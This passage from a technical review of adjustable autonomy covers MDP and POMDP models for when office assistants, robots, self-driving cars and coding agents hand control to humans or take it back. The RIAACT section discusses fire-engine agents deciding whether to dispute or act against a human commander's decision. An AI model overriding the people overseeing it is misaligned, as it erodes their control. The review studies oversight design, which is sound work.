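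The authors ignore the early postponements because, they say, the equations are a simplification. But colleagues would notice a meeting that moved twice before anyone had asked the missing person about it. In the first case, Friday used all three postponements its reward function allowed. The comparison therefore leaves out a part of Friday's behaviour that mattered to the team.

The agreement is also less impressive than a successful prediction about people would be, because the same researchers built both models with similar assumptions about reply times, the harm caused by waiting, and the quality of decisions. The match is good evidence that the MDP implemented the strategy model correctly. But if the assumptions about the office were wrong, the two models could agree and both be wrong.

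Scerri and colleagues also counted how many actions Friday took for each meeting, excluding the times it chose to wait. The number varied widely, so Friday was not applying one fixed routine. The count covers only the steps Friday took before somebody made the decision, and Friday's full plans were often longer. The count doesn't measure whether the long sequences turned out better than short ones would have.

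### When is an MDP worth building?

The three-line HA program that replaced the MDP for the auctions closed them at almost the same times. The difference was at most six percentage points of the time available, or just under six hours in a four-day auction.

The short program used only the number of bids to estimate how good its own choice would be. The MDP also used the quality of the best bid and its lead over the next one, so it reacted more to each new bid. That extra information made little difference because the auctions were very similar to each other. The test covered only three auctions, and agents had settled all three without human help, so it included none of the unusual cases.

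A fixed strategy does worse when response times vary. The earlier example can show how much worse. In it, the human's decision is worth 10, the agent's is worth 4, and the penalty for waiting grows exponentially. Suppose that requests are split equally among three groups of people, who take an average of five minutes, 20 minutes and an hour to reply.

| Rule for taking control back | Average value |
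|---|---|
| Never ask | 4.00 |
| Wait five minutes for everybody | 5.34 |
| Wait ten minutes for everybody | 5.66 |
| Wait 24.8 minutes, 11.0 minutes or not at all, depending on the person | 6.04 |

The best single limit is ten minutes, which provides about four-fifths of the benefit of tailoring the wait to each person. If everyone replied at the same average rate, the best single limit would provide the full benefit.

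Even the last row doesn't need an MDP, because a designer could work out the three waiting times once and store them in a short list. The MDP becomes useful when the situation changes during the wait, such as when the user leaves the building, or when an action changes the penalty for later ones, as each postponement does. Meetings had both features and the auctions had neither. The analysis was useful even where the MDP wasn't, because the group could tell from its existing model of which differences mattered that three lines would be enough.

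### Why did the serious mistakes stop?

Scerri and colleagues think the strongest evidence for the MDP is that none of the four earlier failures happened again. The remaining mistakes were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary.

Several months without a repeat is encouraging, but luck is hard to rule out. Scerri and colleagues do not say how long the decision trees had been in use when the failures occurred, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate to compare with the MDP's. They also decided themselves which mistakes were serious enough to count.

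It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the MDP's ability to plan ahead. The endless delays stopped because the designers made the penalty for a fourth postponement infinite, and a simple limit of three would have had the same effect. The wrongful cancellations stopped because the reward function included a large penalty for them, and a one-shot rule could also have used that penalty.

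Planning mattered more when the user didn't answer. Friday could then postpone the meeting to give the user more time, whereas before, it had to guess when the time limit ran out. But a programmer could also have written a rule to postpone once before deciding alone. The group compared the MDP only with the decision trees it had replaced. Hand-written rules with sensible limits would have been a harder test.

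The system also changed during the seven months. Chalupsky and colleagues mention interruptions for bug fixes and improvements. Users could forbid particular actions, and some began to arrive a minute or two early in case Friday decided that they were late and postponed the meeting. These users were preventing some of Friday's mistakes by adapting to it.

There was no control group of people working without agents or with simpler ones. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe were all users, as the names on their chart of monitored meetings show. They understood why Friday behaved as it did and had an interest in its success, so they may have been more patient with it than other office workers would be. But two of them had suffered from the earlier failures and would probably have noticed if these had happened again.

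The group also could not measure how close Friday's decisions were to optimal, which Scerri and colleagues attribute to the subjectivity of users' feedback. Less subjective measures would have helped, such as how often a user arrived on time for a meeting Friday had just postponed, or how often someone reversed a decision Friday had made alone. They report neither, so their conclusion that the decisions were reasonable but not always optimal rests mainly on their own experience.

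### What users gained and what they disliked

Both papers describe practical benefits. Group members sent very few emails to say they would be late, because the Fridays notified the others. Nobody had to email the group each week to find a speaker, and people spent less time waiting in meeting rooms. These claims are plausible, but neither paper gives figures for emails or waiting times before and after the group began using the agents.

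Some of the popular features had little to do with transfers of control. People often used a web page where the Fridays posted their users' locations. They also ordered so many lunches through their agents that the owner of a local Subway restaurant talked about marketing to computers. The MDP did not handle these orders, so their popularity is evidence that people liked having an assistant, but not that the assistant was good at deciding when to ask.

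The location page was also something users disliked. Friday needed to know where its user was, but people felt they had less privacy when it tracked them and published their location. They also worried about the security of the credit card numbers they used to pay for lunch. The reward function had no term for either concern. Closer tracking could help Friday make better decisions, and the model had no penalty for it.

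Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) returned to these problems in *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why*, which draws lessons about privacy, adjustable autonomy and social norms. Adjustable autonomy can confuse users when the agent learns. Chalupsky and colleagues say that the MDP could already learn some probabilities, such as the chance that a user would arrive on time. Suppose an agent also learned how quickly its user replies. In the example above, it should wait 11 minutes for a user who takes 20 minutes to reply on average, but if several slow replies raised that estimate to an hour, it should stop asking. The change would be correct according to the model, but the user would see only that the agent had stopped asking and started deciding alone.

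The agents could also let people get around social norms. It can be awkward to tell a senior colleague that you will be late, or to refuse when the head of the group asks you to give a talk. A user could instead let their Friday agent announce the delay, or have it enter a bid listing them as able but unwilling to speak. The reward function included the inconvenience of a delay to colleagues, but not the embarrassment that would normally make someone hesitate to ask for one.

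## What if the agent cannot see whether the person is ready?

Friday, the office assistant, treated an idle keyboard as a sign that its user was away. A user who was at their desk reading on paper could therefore lose control of a decision they were free to make. Friday's mistake was to guess the user's state and then act as if the guess were certain. The policy's action would have been sensible if the user had been away.

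Friday knew the team's current plans, but it could only guess whether its user was present and able to answer. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) can model this uncertainty. It has the same states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards as an MDP, but instead of seeing the state, the agent gets an observation after each action, such as an idle keyboard or a reply. The model includes the probability of each observation in each state. The agent uses the model and its observations to calculate a probability for every possible state. These probabilities make up its belief, and a POMDP's policy gives an action for every belief.

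### Updating a belief

If the agent has belief b, takes action a and then observes o, its new probability for state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / N.

The sum is over every state s that the agent might have been in, and O is the probability of the observation. N is the numerator summed over all possible s′, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Friday starts with an 80% probability that its user is at their desk. A user at their desk leaves the keyboard idle for ten minutes 30% of the time, and an absent user's keyboard is always idle. The chance that the user is there and the keyboard is idle is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the chance that the user is away and the keyboard is idle is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. After ten idle minutes, Friday should lower its probability that the user is at the desk to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.2), or about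 55%.

Friday now sends a request. A user at their desk has a 50% chance of replying in the next time slot, and a user who is away has a 10% chance. If no reply comes, Friday multiplies each of the two earlier numbers by the chance of silence, which gives 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.12 for a user at the desk and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for a user who is away. The probability that the user is at the desk falls to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.18) = 40%, and after a second slot of silence it falls to 27%. The earlier example of a request that might never have arrived used the same reasoning. A POMDP extends it to any number of hidden states and lets the agent combine silence with evidence from its sensors.

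### Acting on a belief

In the earlier example with four time slots, the team loses 1 by waiting in slot 0, 2 in slot 1 and 9 in slot 2. A reply is worth 10 and the assistant's own decision is worth 4. If the user stays in one place, only three plans are worth considering.

| Plan | Value if the user is at the desk | Value if the user is away | Value if there is a 55% chance that the user is at the desk |
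|---|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ask for one slot, then decide | 6 | 3.6 | 4.91 |
| Ask for two slots, then decide | 6.5 | 2.34 | 4.61 |

An assistant that assumes the user is away when the keyboard is idle will decide at once, while one that assumes the user is there will ask for two slots. If one of these assumptions has a 55% chance of being right, the best plan is between the two, and neither assistant would choose it.

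Asking for one slot is best whenever the probability that the user is at the desk is between about 17% and 72%, so Friday doesn't need precise figures. If users at their desks left the keyboard idle only 10% of the time, seeing an idle keyboard would lower the probability to 29% instead of 55%, and asking for one slot would still be best.

The example also shows how much better sensing would help. If Friday could always tell whether the user was at the desk, it would ask for two slots when they were there and decide at once when they were not. This plan would average 5.36, which is 0.45 more than the best plan without that knowledge. A designer could weigh that gain against the loss of privacy, which users disliked when Friday tracked them.

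### Ignoring beliefs that cannot arise

A POMDP is harder to solve than an MDP. An MDP has a limited number of states, but a belief is a probability and can take any value between 0 and 1, so the program can't go through the beliefs one at a time. Exact methods use the fact that each plan's value is a straight line when plotted against the belief, like the lines in Horvitz's LookOut. They keep every plan that is best for at least one belief and discard the rest.

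The trouble is the number of plans, because each one has to specify what to do after every possible observation. With three actions and five possible observations, there are three one-step plans, 729 two-step plans and about 600 trillion three-step plans. Exact methods discard plans as they go, but they have to solve a small optimization problem each time they check whether a plan can be dropped.

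In *Exploiting Belief Bounds*, Varakantham, Maheswaran and Tambe (2005) reduced this work by ignoring beliefs that cannot arise. In *Towards efficient planning for real world partially observable domains*, Varakantham (2007) explains the methods in detail and criticizes the fully observed MDPs used in personal assistants, including the 2002 model, for ignoring uncertainty about what the agent observes.

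In the test problem, a group of people has several tasks, such as writing a paper, to finish before a deadline. At each step, an agent can wait, ask a user how a task is going, or give the task to somebody else. Asking disturbs the user, who may not answer. Without an answer, the agent has only a noisy estimate of the progress that the user could have told it exactly.

One version has five levels of progress, from 0 to 100%, and five decision points. Varakantham describes three ways to narrow the range of beliefs:

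- **Leave out impossible states.** Suppose a task can advance by at most one level per step and starts at 0 or 25%. It can't have reached 75% by the second decision point or 100% by the third, so the program can drop those states at those times.
- **Limit the probability of each remaining state.** If there is at most a 10% chance that the task started at 25%, it probably won't be at 50% one step later. The program calculates the highest probability that each state could have and ignores beliefs that exceed it.
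- **Set separate limits for each action and observation.** An agent that has just seen signs of slow progress has a different range of possible beliefs from one that has just seen signs of fast progress. A single range wide enough for both would include beliefs that neither agent could have.

The idle keyboard example shows why this saves time. If Friday's initial probability always lay between 20% and 70%, the program could immediately discard two of the three plans without losing anything, because asking for one slot is best throughout that range. Dropping a plan early also eliminates all the longer plans that would have contained it.

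Varakantham and colleagues added these techniques to two of the fastest exact algorithms and made them at least ten times faster, but they were still too slow for larger problems. When Varakantham later tested ten task-management problems with a limit of 20,000 seconds (about five and a half hours), no exact method solved any of them, with or without the new techniques.

Varakantham then added an approximation that keeps a plan only if it beats the others by at least a small amount, ε, for some belief. The total loss is at most 2ε times the number of observations times the number of steps. With five of each and an ε of 0.01, the maximum loss is 0.5. The approximation didn't finish in time by itself either, but with the third technique it took less than 100 seconds. On one problem, this combination was 67 times as fast as the approximation with the first technique.

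Other approximate methods were available, but their guarantees were useless here because the possible error grows with the gap between the largest and smallest rewards. Users could forbid actions, as they could with Friday, and the model gave forbidden actions a reward of minus infinity, which made the possible error infinite.

Excluding beliefs is safe only if the transition probabilities are right. If the model gives a task no chance of advancing two levels in one step, and a user advances it that far, the agent will assign the true state a probability of zero. No later observation can correct this, because each update multiplies the old probability, which is zero. Giving unlikely events a small probability would avoid the problem, but the program would then have to consider many of the beliefs it had been able to ignore.

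### Handovers that take several steps

In the office models, a user takes control as soon as the agent hands it over, even if the reply takes a while. But someone supervising several robots may have to look up from other work, find the right screen and understand what a robot is doing before steering it. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy*, Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues (2010) include this gradual process in the state of what they call a Mixed MDP.

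The Mixed MDP combines two ordinary MDPs, one for the robot and one for the human supervisor. Both have the same states and goals, but the robot and the human have different actions, with different costs and chances of success. The Mixed MDP also adds the supervisor's level of attention, from 0 to n. A level might stand for how often the supervisor checks on the robot, such as once every five minutes.

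Each action in the Mixed MDP has two parts. One is what the robot or the human does, and the other is a request to raise, lower or keep the level of attention. Three rules apply:

- Attention can rise by only one level at a time.
- The human can control the robot only at the highest level.
- The human can give control back to the robot at any time.

A request for more attention may fail because the supervisor is busy or refuses. The model includes the probability of failure, and the reward subtracts a penalty that depends on the action and the current level of attention. The robot therefore has to call for help before it needs it, but not so early that it wastes the supervisor's time.

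For example, suppose that attention has to rise from level 0 to level 2 before a robot reaches difficult ground. The robot can make one request per move, and each request has an 80% chance of raising attention by one level. Each move after the first request costs 1 in the supervisor's time, and arriving without a supervisor in control costs 10. (These numbers are invented.)

| First request | Chance that the supervisor is ready | Expected cost |
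|---|---|---|
| 2 moves before | 64% | 5.6 |
| 3 moves before | 90% | 4.0 |
| 4 moves before | 97% | 4.3 |

The robot should make its first request three moves before it reaches the difficult ground. If one successful request were enough, it should wait until two moves before. A robot using a model that treats the handover as a single step would therefore make its first request too late.

Mouaddib and colleagues illustrated the model with a robot that has to take pictures at three places on a 7 × 7 grid, where some cells are hard for it to cross alone. They also tried it on a real Koala robot, which drove itself through open areas and asked an operator for help in cluttered ones. The trial shows that the method can run on a robot, but not how much better it does than simpler rules, such as always calling for help three cells before an obstacle.

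The Mixed MDP also works when the supervisor ignores its advice. Its policy gives an action for every combination of position and attention level, so if the supervisor suddenly hands control back, the robot can carry on from wherever it is. However, the robot has to know the supervisor's level of attention. This assumption is reasonable if operators acknowledge each request on a screen and then pay attention, but an operator who clicks the button and goes back to other work will appear ready when they are not.

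### Handing over a moving car

A car that can drive itself only on some roads has less time to find out whether its driver is ready. Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016), in *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, treat the driver's condition as hidden and divide the problem between two models, one for the seconds of a handover and one for the whole route.

The handover model is a POMDP. Its state includes the time left, the car's last message and the driver's condition, such as being distracted. The car observes the driver only through imperfect sensors. It can send a message, or abandon the handover and pull over. The model also accounts for the annoyance that repeated messages cause, so the car has a reason to start gently and become more persistent if the driver doesn't respond.

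Solving the POMDP for different situations gives the probability that a handover will succeed in each one. The route planner uses only this result, written ρ. Its state consists of the car's position on the road network and who is driving. If x is driving and tries to hand over to somebody else, the chance that the car reaches position s′ with y in control is

T_x(s′ | s, a) × ρ(y | s, x).

T_x describes what happens to the car while x drives. It also applies during a handover attempt, because x remains in control. If nobody requests a handover, control stays where it is, so the car can't give up control without first trying to transfer it.

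Separating the models keeps them small. In a made-up example, a city has 10,000 intersections, and a handover has 60 one-second steps, four possible last messages and three possible conditions of the driver. A single model with every combination would have 7.2 million states. Separate models would have 720 states for the handover and 20,000 for the route, one per intersection for each of the two possible drivers.

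The route planner can then account for the handover when choosing roads. Suppose one route takes 20 minutes but requires the driver to take over partway, while another takes 22 minutes and the car can drive it all. If the handover fails, pulling over adds 15 minutes. With a 90% chance of success, the first route takes 20 + 0.1 × 15 = 21.5 minutes on average, so it is better. If the chance is only 80%, the average rises to 23 minutes, and the car should take the second route.

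The separation also loses information. If the driver has just ignored several messages, they may well ignore the next ones too. A route planner whose state includes only the car's position and who is driving can't take this into account. The designer could add the driver's recent behaviour to the state, but this would make the model larger.

### Guaranteeing that somebody can drive

Wray and colleagues define a live state as one in which whoever is in control can drive. The human can drive on any road, but the car can drive itself only on some. If the car is still driving itself when it enters an unsuitable road, it reaches a dead end, which in the model means it has no route to the destination.

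A policy is strong if it guarantees that the car never leaves the live states, and weak otherwise. A system is strong if its best policy is strong. This standard is as strict as the one for forbidden states in Friday's MDP, which could make the assistant stop asking too soon. The car avoids a similar problem because it can safely pull over if the driver never responds.

The guarantee therefore depends on the car always being able to pull over safely. This may not be possible in a tunnel, on a narrow bridge or in fast traffic with no hard shoulder. A designer could deal with known places like these by requiring the handover to finish before the car reaches them. Unexpected obstructions, such as a hard shoulder full of broken-down cars, are harder to deal with.

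Wray and colleagues tested the model on real road maps of ten cities and reported benefits from letting the car and the human share the driving. The Recorder (2016), a Massachusetts newspaper, described the research as theoretical work with experiments in a driving simulator. Tests on real maps are good evidence about how routes and handovers fit together, but they can't show whether the handover model predicts how tired or distracted people will respond to a message. The probabilities in ρ depend on those responses.

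### Does the state need to remember recent errors?

A person who has handed work to an AI agent can also be unsure whether the agent is still reliable enough to continue. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the agent's recent mistakes help to answer this. A coding agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing result may then lead to another mistake. If errors cluster like this, two projects in the same condition can carry different risks when only one has just had an error. A model whose state doesn't record past errors would assign both projects the same risk.

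Yan and colleagues studied logs of coding agents working on five software projects. They counted action errors, which are invalid steps, and state errors, which are false statements about the project. About 5.3 minutes into one session, an agent tried to open a script at the wrong location, although an earlier search had shown the right one. At 8.4 minutes, it reported that a piece of setup code was missing, although it had already looked at a file that contained the code.

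They compared two models of when errors happen. In the baseline model, the error rate depends on the project, the kind of error, the AI model and how long the session has run. In the other, a Hawkes model, each incident can also temporarily raise the error rate. They fitted both models to earlier sessions and tested them on 78 later ones, which contained 52 incidents.

The Hawkes model predicted the timing of errors better, by 10.0 nats (a unit of log likelihood), with a 90% interval from 3.0 to 17.6. A model scores well if it predicts a high error rate when errors occur and a low rate the rest of the time. The gain averages about 0.19 nats over 52 incidents, which is like giving each incident a 21% higher probability. The improvement is useful, but errors remain hard to predict.

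The evidence is also weaker than the number of sessions suggests. Only 23 of the 52 incidents followed an earlier one in the same session, so there was no history to learn from for the other 29. An earlier test with 26 sessions and 20 incidents was inconclusive, with a gain of 1.9 nats and a 95% interval that included zero. Yan and colleagues chose the larger test after exploring the same data, and call their analysis exploratory. The larger test's interval doesn't account for that exploration, or for mistakes in deciding what counted as an error.

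Including the history of failures also improved the predictions in a second dataset, by 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions, with a 90% interval from 1.9 to 7.0. This dataset contains 950 runs in which agents worked on tasks with conflicting goals. There were 270 failures in 9,017 decisions, mostly technical slips such as a command with a missing part.

Better prediction does not prove that one error causes the next. Some sessions may be harder than others in ways that the baseline model doesn't capture. An early error would then be a sign of a hard session, and more errors would follow even if somebody corrected the first one immediately. The difference hardly matters for prediction, but it matters a great deal for control, because correcting an error prevents later ones only if it would have caused them.

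### Memory that fades

Yan and colleagues model a process in which every past incident affects the current risk. Recording every incident and its time would make the MDP's state keep growing, so they use memory variables that fade instead. Each one rises by 1 when an incident happens and then decays at a fixed rate, β, so after a time h without incidents it has been multiplied by e^(−βh).

A single number can then replace the list, like the running total of bother in Cheng's model, because the contributions of all past incidents shrink by the same factor. For example, if a memory shrinks by a factor of e every 3.2 minutes, two incidents 2.2 minutes ago leave about the same total as one incident just now. If the error rate depends only on this total, histories with the same total lead to the same predictions, and the process is Markov again.

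A single decay rate may not fit the data, so the models use several. For the coding logs, they use four for each kind of error, with timescales from 0.8 to 3.2 minutes. In the session with the misplaced script, the two errors were about three minutes apart. By the second error, the fastest-decaying memory of the first had fallen to 2% of its original value and the slowest to 39%. A weighted combination of such memories can approximate many other patterns of forgetting.

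### Choosing when to take over and how much to check

Yan and colleagues then built a simulated project with two modes. In one, a human directs the work with help from an AI and decides how much effort to put into checking. In the other, the AI works alone with only a minimal automatic safeguard. Their method, Hawkes-PPO, gives the memory variables to PPO, a standard learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error in the simulation.

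The policy sets the human's work and checking effort, and how urgently to switch modes. Urgency is a rate, ν, so the switch happens at a random time, after 1/ν time units on average. This random timing suits gradually reassigning a supervisor but not an emergency, which Yan and colleagues leave to a separate override.

The best rate has a simple form if the value of each mode is known. Switching has a fee of 0.2, and a rate of ν costs a further 0.15ν² per unit of time. If the other mode is worth G more than the current one, the best rate is

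ν = (G − 0.2) / 0.3,

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 4. If G is 0.5, the rate is 1. If G is less than the fee, there should be no switch. The same rule covers takeovers and the return of autonomy, because G is the advantage of whichever mode is not in use.

In the simulation, the takeover rate rose after incidents in autonomous mode. After a period of human control without incidents, checking effort fell and the rate of return to autonomy rose. The table shows the overall score, which combines the project's benefits with all its costs and risks. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better.

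| Policy | Score when AI starts in control | Score when the human starts in control |
|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal benchmark with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Hawkes-PPO | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| PPO without fading memories | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI always in control | −98.1 | Not applicable |
| Human always in control | Not applicable | −96.0 |

The version without fading memories still had the number of incidents, but not how recent they were. When the human started in control, this version did worse than never switching. Timing information can therefore determine whether switching is worthwhile. The result may be specific to PPO, though, since the same memories did not improve two other learning algorithms, SAC and DDPG. The comparison also used one trained policy for each method, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary across training runs.

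These scores are separate from the evidence in the coding logs, which supports the claim that past errors help predict future ones. In the simulation, past errors cause future ones by design. Checking weakens this effect, and full effort removes it. If real errors cluster because some tasks are hard, checking could still catch mistakes, but it would not prevent the next ones in the way the simulation assumes.

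The right amount of human control depends heavily on how strong this effect of past incidents is. When AI started in control, the human was in charge for 46% of the time in the standard simulation. This fell to 1% when Yan and colleagues halved the effect, and rose to 74% when they increased it by half. The human's share also fell from 76% to 14% as the fixed cost of human control rose from 0.75 to 1.25 times its standard value. A company would need good estimates of both the effect and the cost before it could rely on such a policy, and the coding logs contain too few repeated errors to estimate the effect precisely.

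The supervisor in the simulation also sees each incident as soon as it happens, but a false statement about a project may go unnoticed until somebody relies on it. In the model of the coding logs, even the slowest-fading memory of an error falls to about 4% of its original value in ten minutes. A supervisor who discovers the error after that would learn almost nothing from it about the current risk, even though the risk was high while the error was hidden. Yan and colleagues suggest that the supervisor could keep an estimate of undiscovered incidents, which would turn the problem back into a POMDP.

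## What if the human and the agent disagree about the decision or about who controls it?

An attentive supervisor who answers at once can still be wrong. In the 2002 model, the process ends as soon as somebody decides, and the reward treats the user's answer as correct. That assumption is reasonable when the question is whether the user will come to a meeting, but riskier when the user commands a team whose members can see things the commander can't.

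Tambe and Scerri, two of the three people behind the 2002 model, also worked on DEFACTO, a disaster simulation system. Schurr, Marecki and colleagues present it in *The Future of Disaster Response* as a way for people and teams of agents to work together. A human incident commander oversees the whole scene, while each agent runs one fire engine and has information about its own surroundings. The fires spread too fast for anybody to give the commander every engine's local view. A commander might, for instance, send most engines to the largest fire while a smaller fire is about to reach the building next door.

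In these simulations, the commander's input sometimes made the team perform worse. Schurr and colleagues concluded that agents should neither accept nor reject human input blindly. So when agents think the human has made a mistake, they have to choose whether to carry out the decision anyway or take scarce time to try to settle the disagreement.

### Decisions in dispute

RIAACT, short for Resolving Inconsistencies in Adjustable Autonomy in Continuous Time, adds disagreement to the state. Before a decision is made, the state records only who has control. Afterwards, it records who decided and whether the other side agrees. A human decision counts as disputed if the agents expect it to reduce the team's reward substantially. If the agents lack the information to object, the decision counts as agreed.

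RIAACT has four actions. Whoever has control can decide or transfer control. Once there is a decision, the team can execute it or, if it is in dispute, try to resolve the disagreement first. RIAACT doesn't specify how people and agents should resolve disagreements. It only requires values for how long that takes and how much better the result will be.

Schurr, Marecki and Tambe gave a fuller account of the method in *Improving adjustable autonomy strategies for time critical domains* (2009). Its rewards are the numbers of buildings saved, out of ten that could catch fire:

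| Who decided | Other side agrees | Other side objects |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 | 7.5 |
| Agents | 6 | 5 |

With these rewards, even a disputed human decision is better than an agreed decision by the agents, so the agents have no reason to overrule the commander if there is time to carry out the commander's plan. They only have to work out whether arguing is worth the time. The 2008 paper gives the reward for an agreed human decision as 6 instead of 10. This must be a misprint, because reaching agreement would then lower the team's reward, and the same paper finds that trying to reach it can be worthwhile.

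### Planning in continuous time

The team earns nothing if it finishes after the deadline, and nobody knows exactly how long each action will take. RIAACT handles this with a time-dependent MDP, which doesn't divide time into steps. For each state, it stores a curve that gives the value of being in that state with any amount of time left. If t is the time left and f(u) is the probability density for an action that takes time u, then

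V(s, t) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) ∫₀ᵗ f(u) [ R(s, a, s′) + V(s′, t − u) ] du.

The reasoning works backward, as in an ordinary MDP, except that each action uses up an uncertain amount of the remaining time. The integral stops at t because anything later is worth nothing. Each action has its own curve, and the policy changes where the curves cross.

In one example, the human takes about three seconds to decide, while each of the agents' actions takes half a second on average. Schurr and colleagues found that if the human has control, they should keep it as long as more than 3.6 seconds remain before the deadline. After that, the agents should decide, even though their decision may be worse, because the human's might come too late. If the agents have control, they should give it to the human as long as more than 3.9 seconds remain. This limit comes earlier because the transfer takes time.

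### Breaking off an argument

Suppose the agents have decided, the human objects, and resolving the disagreement takes nine seconds on average, with a standard deviation of five. Agreement would raise the reward from 5 to 6. If the team can't stop once it starts resolving the disagreement, trying is worthwhile only if the chance of finishing in time is at least 5/6, or 83%. If resolution times are normally distributed, that takes about 13.8 seconds. The team also needs time to carry out the decision, and the limit in the solved policy is 14.8 seconds before the deadline. If less time remains, the agents should go ahead despite the objection.

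The 2009 version lets the team interrupt an action at any moment. This lowers the limit from 14.8 seconds to 5.2, because a failed attempt at agreement no longer leaves the team with no reward. With eight seconds left, for example, the team could argue for six and leave two to carry out the disputed decision. The team has a 27% chance of agreeing within six seconds, so this plan is worth about 0.27 × 6 + 0.73 × 5 = 5.27 (ignoring the small chance that two seconds is too short). Carrying out the disputed decision immediately is worth 5. Arguing without being able to stop is worth only about 2.5, because the team has a 42% chance of agreeing in eight seconds and gets no reward otherwise.

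In the last 5.2 seconds, agreement is so unlikely that even the small risk of running out of time outweighs it.

Friday could already stop waiting after any time step. A continuous-time model that treats "resolve the disagreement" as one long action loses this ability, so the 2009 model, called an interruptible-action time-dependent MDP, restores it.

Agents on a team also have to avoid each raising the same disagreement with the human. In RIAACT, an agent that detects a problem with the commander's decision calls for a joint commitment to resolve it, and the others join that attempt instead of starting their own. Planning for the team this way takes far less computation than using a separate MDP for every agent.

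### Fire engines and a simulated commander

Schurr and colleagues tested RIAACT in DEFACTO with six agents and a simulated human who had just made a decision the agents disputed. The team had 8.7 seconds before the fires spread out of control. The researchers assumed half of the agents' objections were useful, and they tried five distributions for the time needed to settle the dispute. The last column below is calculated from the first two columns and shows the chance of settling the dispute before the deadline.

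| Average time to resolve (seconds) | Standard deviation | Chance of agreement within 8.7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Almost 100% |
| 6 | 4 | 75% |
| 9 | 5 | 48% |
| 12 | 6 | 29% |
| 12 | 2 | 5% |

The experiments compared RIAACT with two fixed rules, always accepting the human's decision and always rejecting it. Each result was an average over 50 runs. In the 2008 tests, RIAACT saved more buildings than either rule. This advantage shrank as agreement took longer, but was still statistically significant when agreement took longest (p = 0.016).

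Some of these gains are hard to explain. Without interruption, resolving a disputed human decision is worthwhile only if the chance of finishing in time is above 7.5/10, or 75%. Only the first case meets this condition once the time to carry out the decision is included. In the other four, the best policy with these rewards is to accept the decision, so RIAACT should do as well as always accepting. Either the simulation gave a larger reward for agreement than the model did, or something else in the set-up helped RIAACT.

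The comparison in the 2009 paper is less one-sided, because it includes a case where RIAACT did worse than a fixed rule. A policy that is optimal in the model can do worse than another in a simulation if the model's times or rewards are somewhat wrong. Trying to reach agreement also does harm if it uses up time and changes nothing.

The researchers used a simulated human so that they could repeat the runs often enough for reliable statistics. The experiments therefore test whether the planning method works when its assumptions hold. They don't show that a real commander could resolve a disagreement with six fire engine agents in nine seconds, or that the agreed plan would be better. In the model, a completed resolution always leads to agreement, and agreement always raises the reward, but a real commander might persuade the agents to drop a correct objection.

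### Taking over without being asked

In RIAACT, control changes hands only when whoever has it gives it up. A person supervising a robot may instead grab the controls. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) includes this possibility in a model called Flip-Team. At each step, the human and the agent each choose to act or do nothing. When the agent is in control, the human acts by trying to take over, and the agent acts by asking to hand over. The takeover succeeds with probability p if only the human acts, and with certainty if both do.

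*Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), a companion paper, contains the proof and points out that the model is equivalent to an MDP with several decision-makers, because both sides minimize the same cost function. The word "game" in the title is slightly misleading, since the two sides share a goal and the only problem is who should pursue it.

The papers use matrices to describe a robot's position and speed, but a single number is enough to show how the model works. Let S be the saving in future costs if the human has control instead of the agent. Let h be the human's cost of switching, such as the effort of turning to a new task, and a the agent's. While the agent is in control, the options have these costs compared with doing nothing:

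| Human | Agent | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Does nothing | 0 |
| Does nothing | Asks to hand over | a |
| Tries to take over | Does nothing | h − pS |
| Takes over | Asks to hand over | h + a − S |

The second option is never best, because the team pays for a request that the human ignores. Comparing the other three in pairs gives three limits:

- An override, in which the human tries to take over unasked, is better than leaving the agent in control if S is above h/p.
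- An agreed handover is better than leaving the agent in control if S is above h + a.
- An agreed handover is better than an override if S is above a/(1 − p).

If h and a are both 1 and p is 0.8, these limits are 1.25, 2 and 5. The agent should keep control if S is below 1.25. Between 1.25 and 5, the human should override, because an attempt will probably succeed and avoids the agent's switching cost. Above 5, the 20% chance of failure outweighs that cost, so the agent should ask to hand over as well.

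If p is only 0.2, the limits are 5, 2 and 1.25. The agent should keep control until S reaches 2 and then hand over by agreement. An override is never best. For example, if S is 3, an override adds 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4 to the cost compared with doing nothing, while an agreed handover lowers it by 1.

All three limits are equal when p = h/(h + a), which is 0.5 here. When p is below this value, the team shouldn't rely on the human to step in unasked. The designer can make overrides more reliable, reduce the effort of taking over, or have the agent ask for help.

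Once the human is in control, the agent can take over only if both agree. They should agree only if the transfer saves more than h + a, so S must be below −2. When p is 0.8 and S is between −2 and 1.25, whoever has control should keep it. This gap prevents control from passing back and forth whenever one side gains a slight advantage.

### A missing comparison

The theorem in the two 2026 papers does not give the limit of 2 for the second case. In the explanation after it, Banik and Hovakimyan have the agent keep control whenever S is below h/p, which is 5 when p is 0.2. If S is 4, this leaves the team 2 worse off than an agreed handover would. Because of their layout, the printed conditions can also be read to mean that the agent hands over as soon as S is above 1.25. That is too early, because a handover leaves the team worse off when S is below 2.

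The problem comes from the proof in the companion paper, which never compares doing nothing with an agreed handover. It compares each only with an override, which gives 5 for doing nothing and 1.25 for an agreed handover, so both appear to be optimal between 1.25 and 5. *Flip Co-op*, an earlier paper (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025), has the same conditions and the same gap.

The gap does no harm when p is above its critical value, because the range in which an override is best then separates the other two ranges. Below that value, a designer should choose the option with the lowest cost in the table instead of using the theorem.

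### A quadrotor coming down

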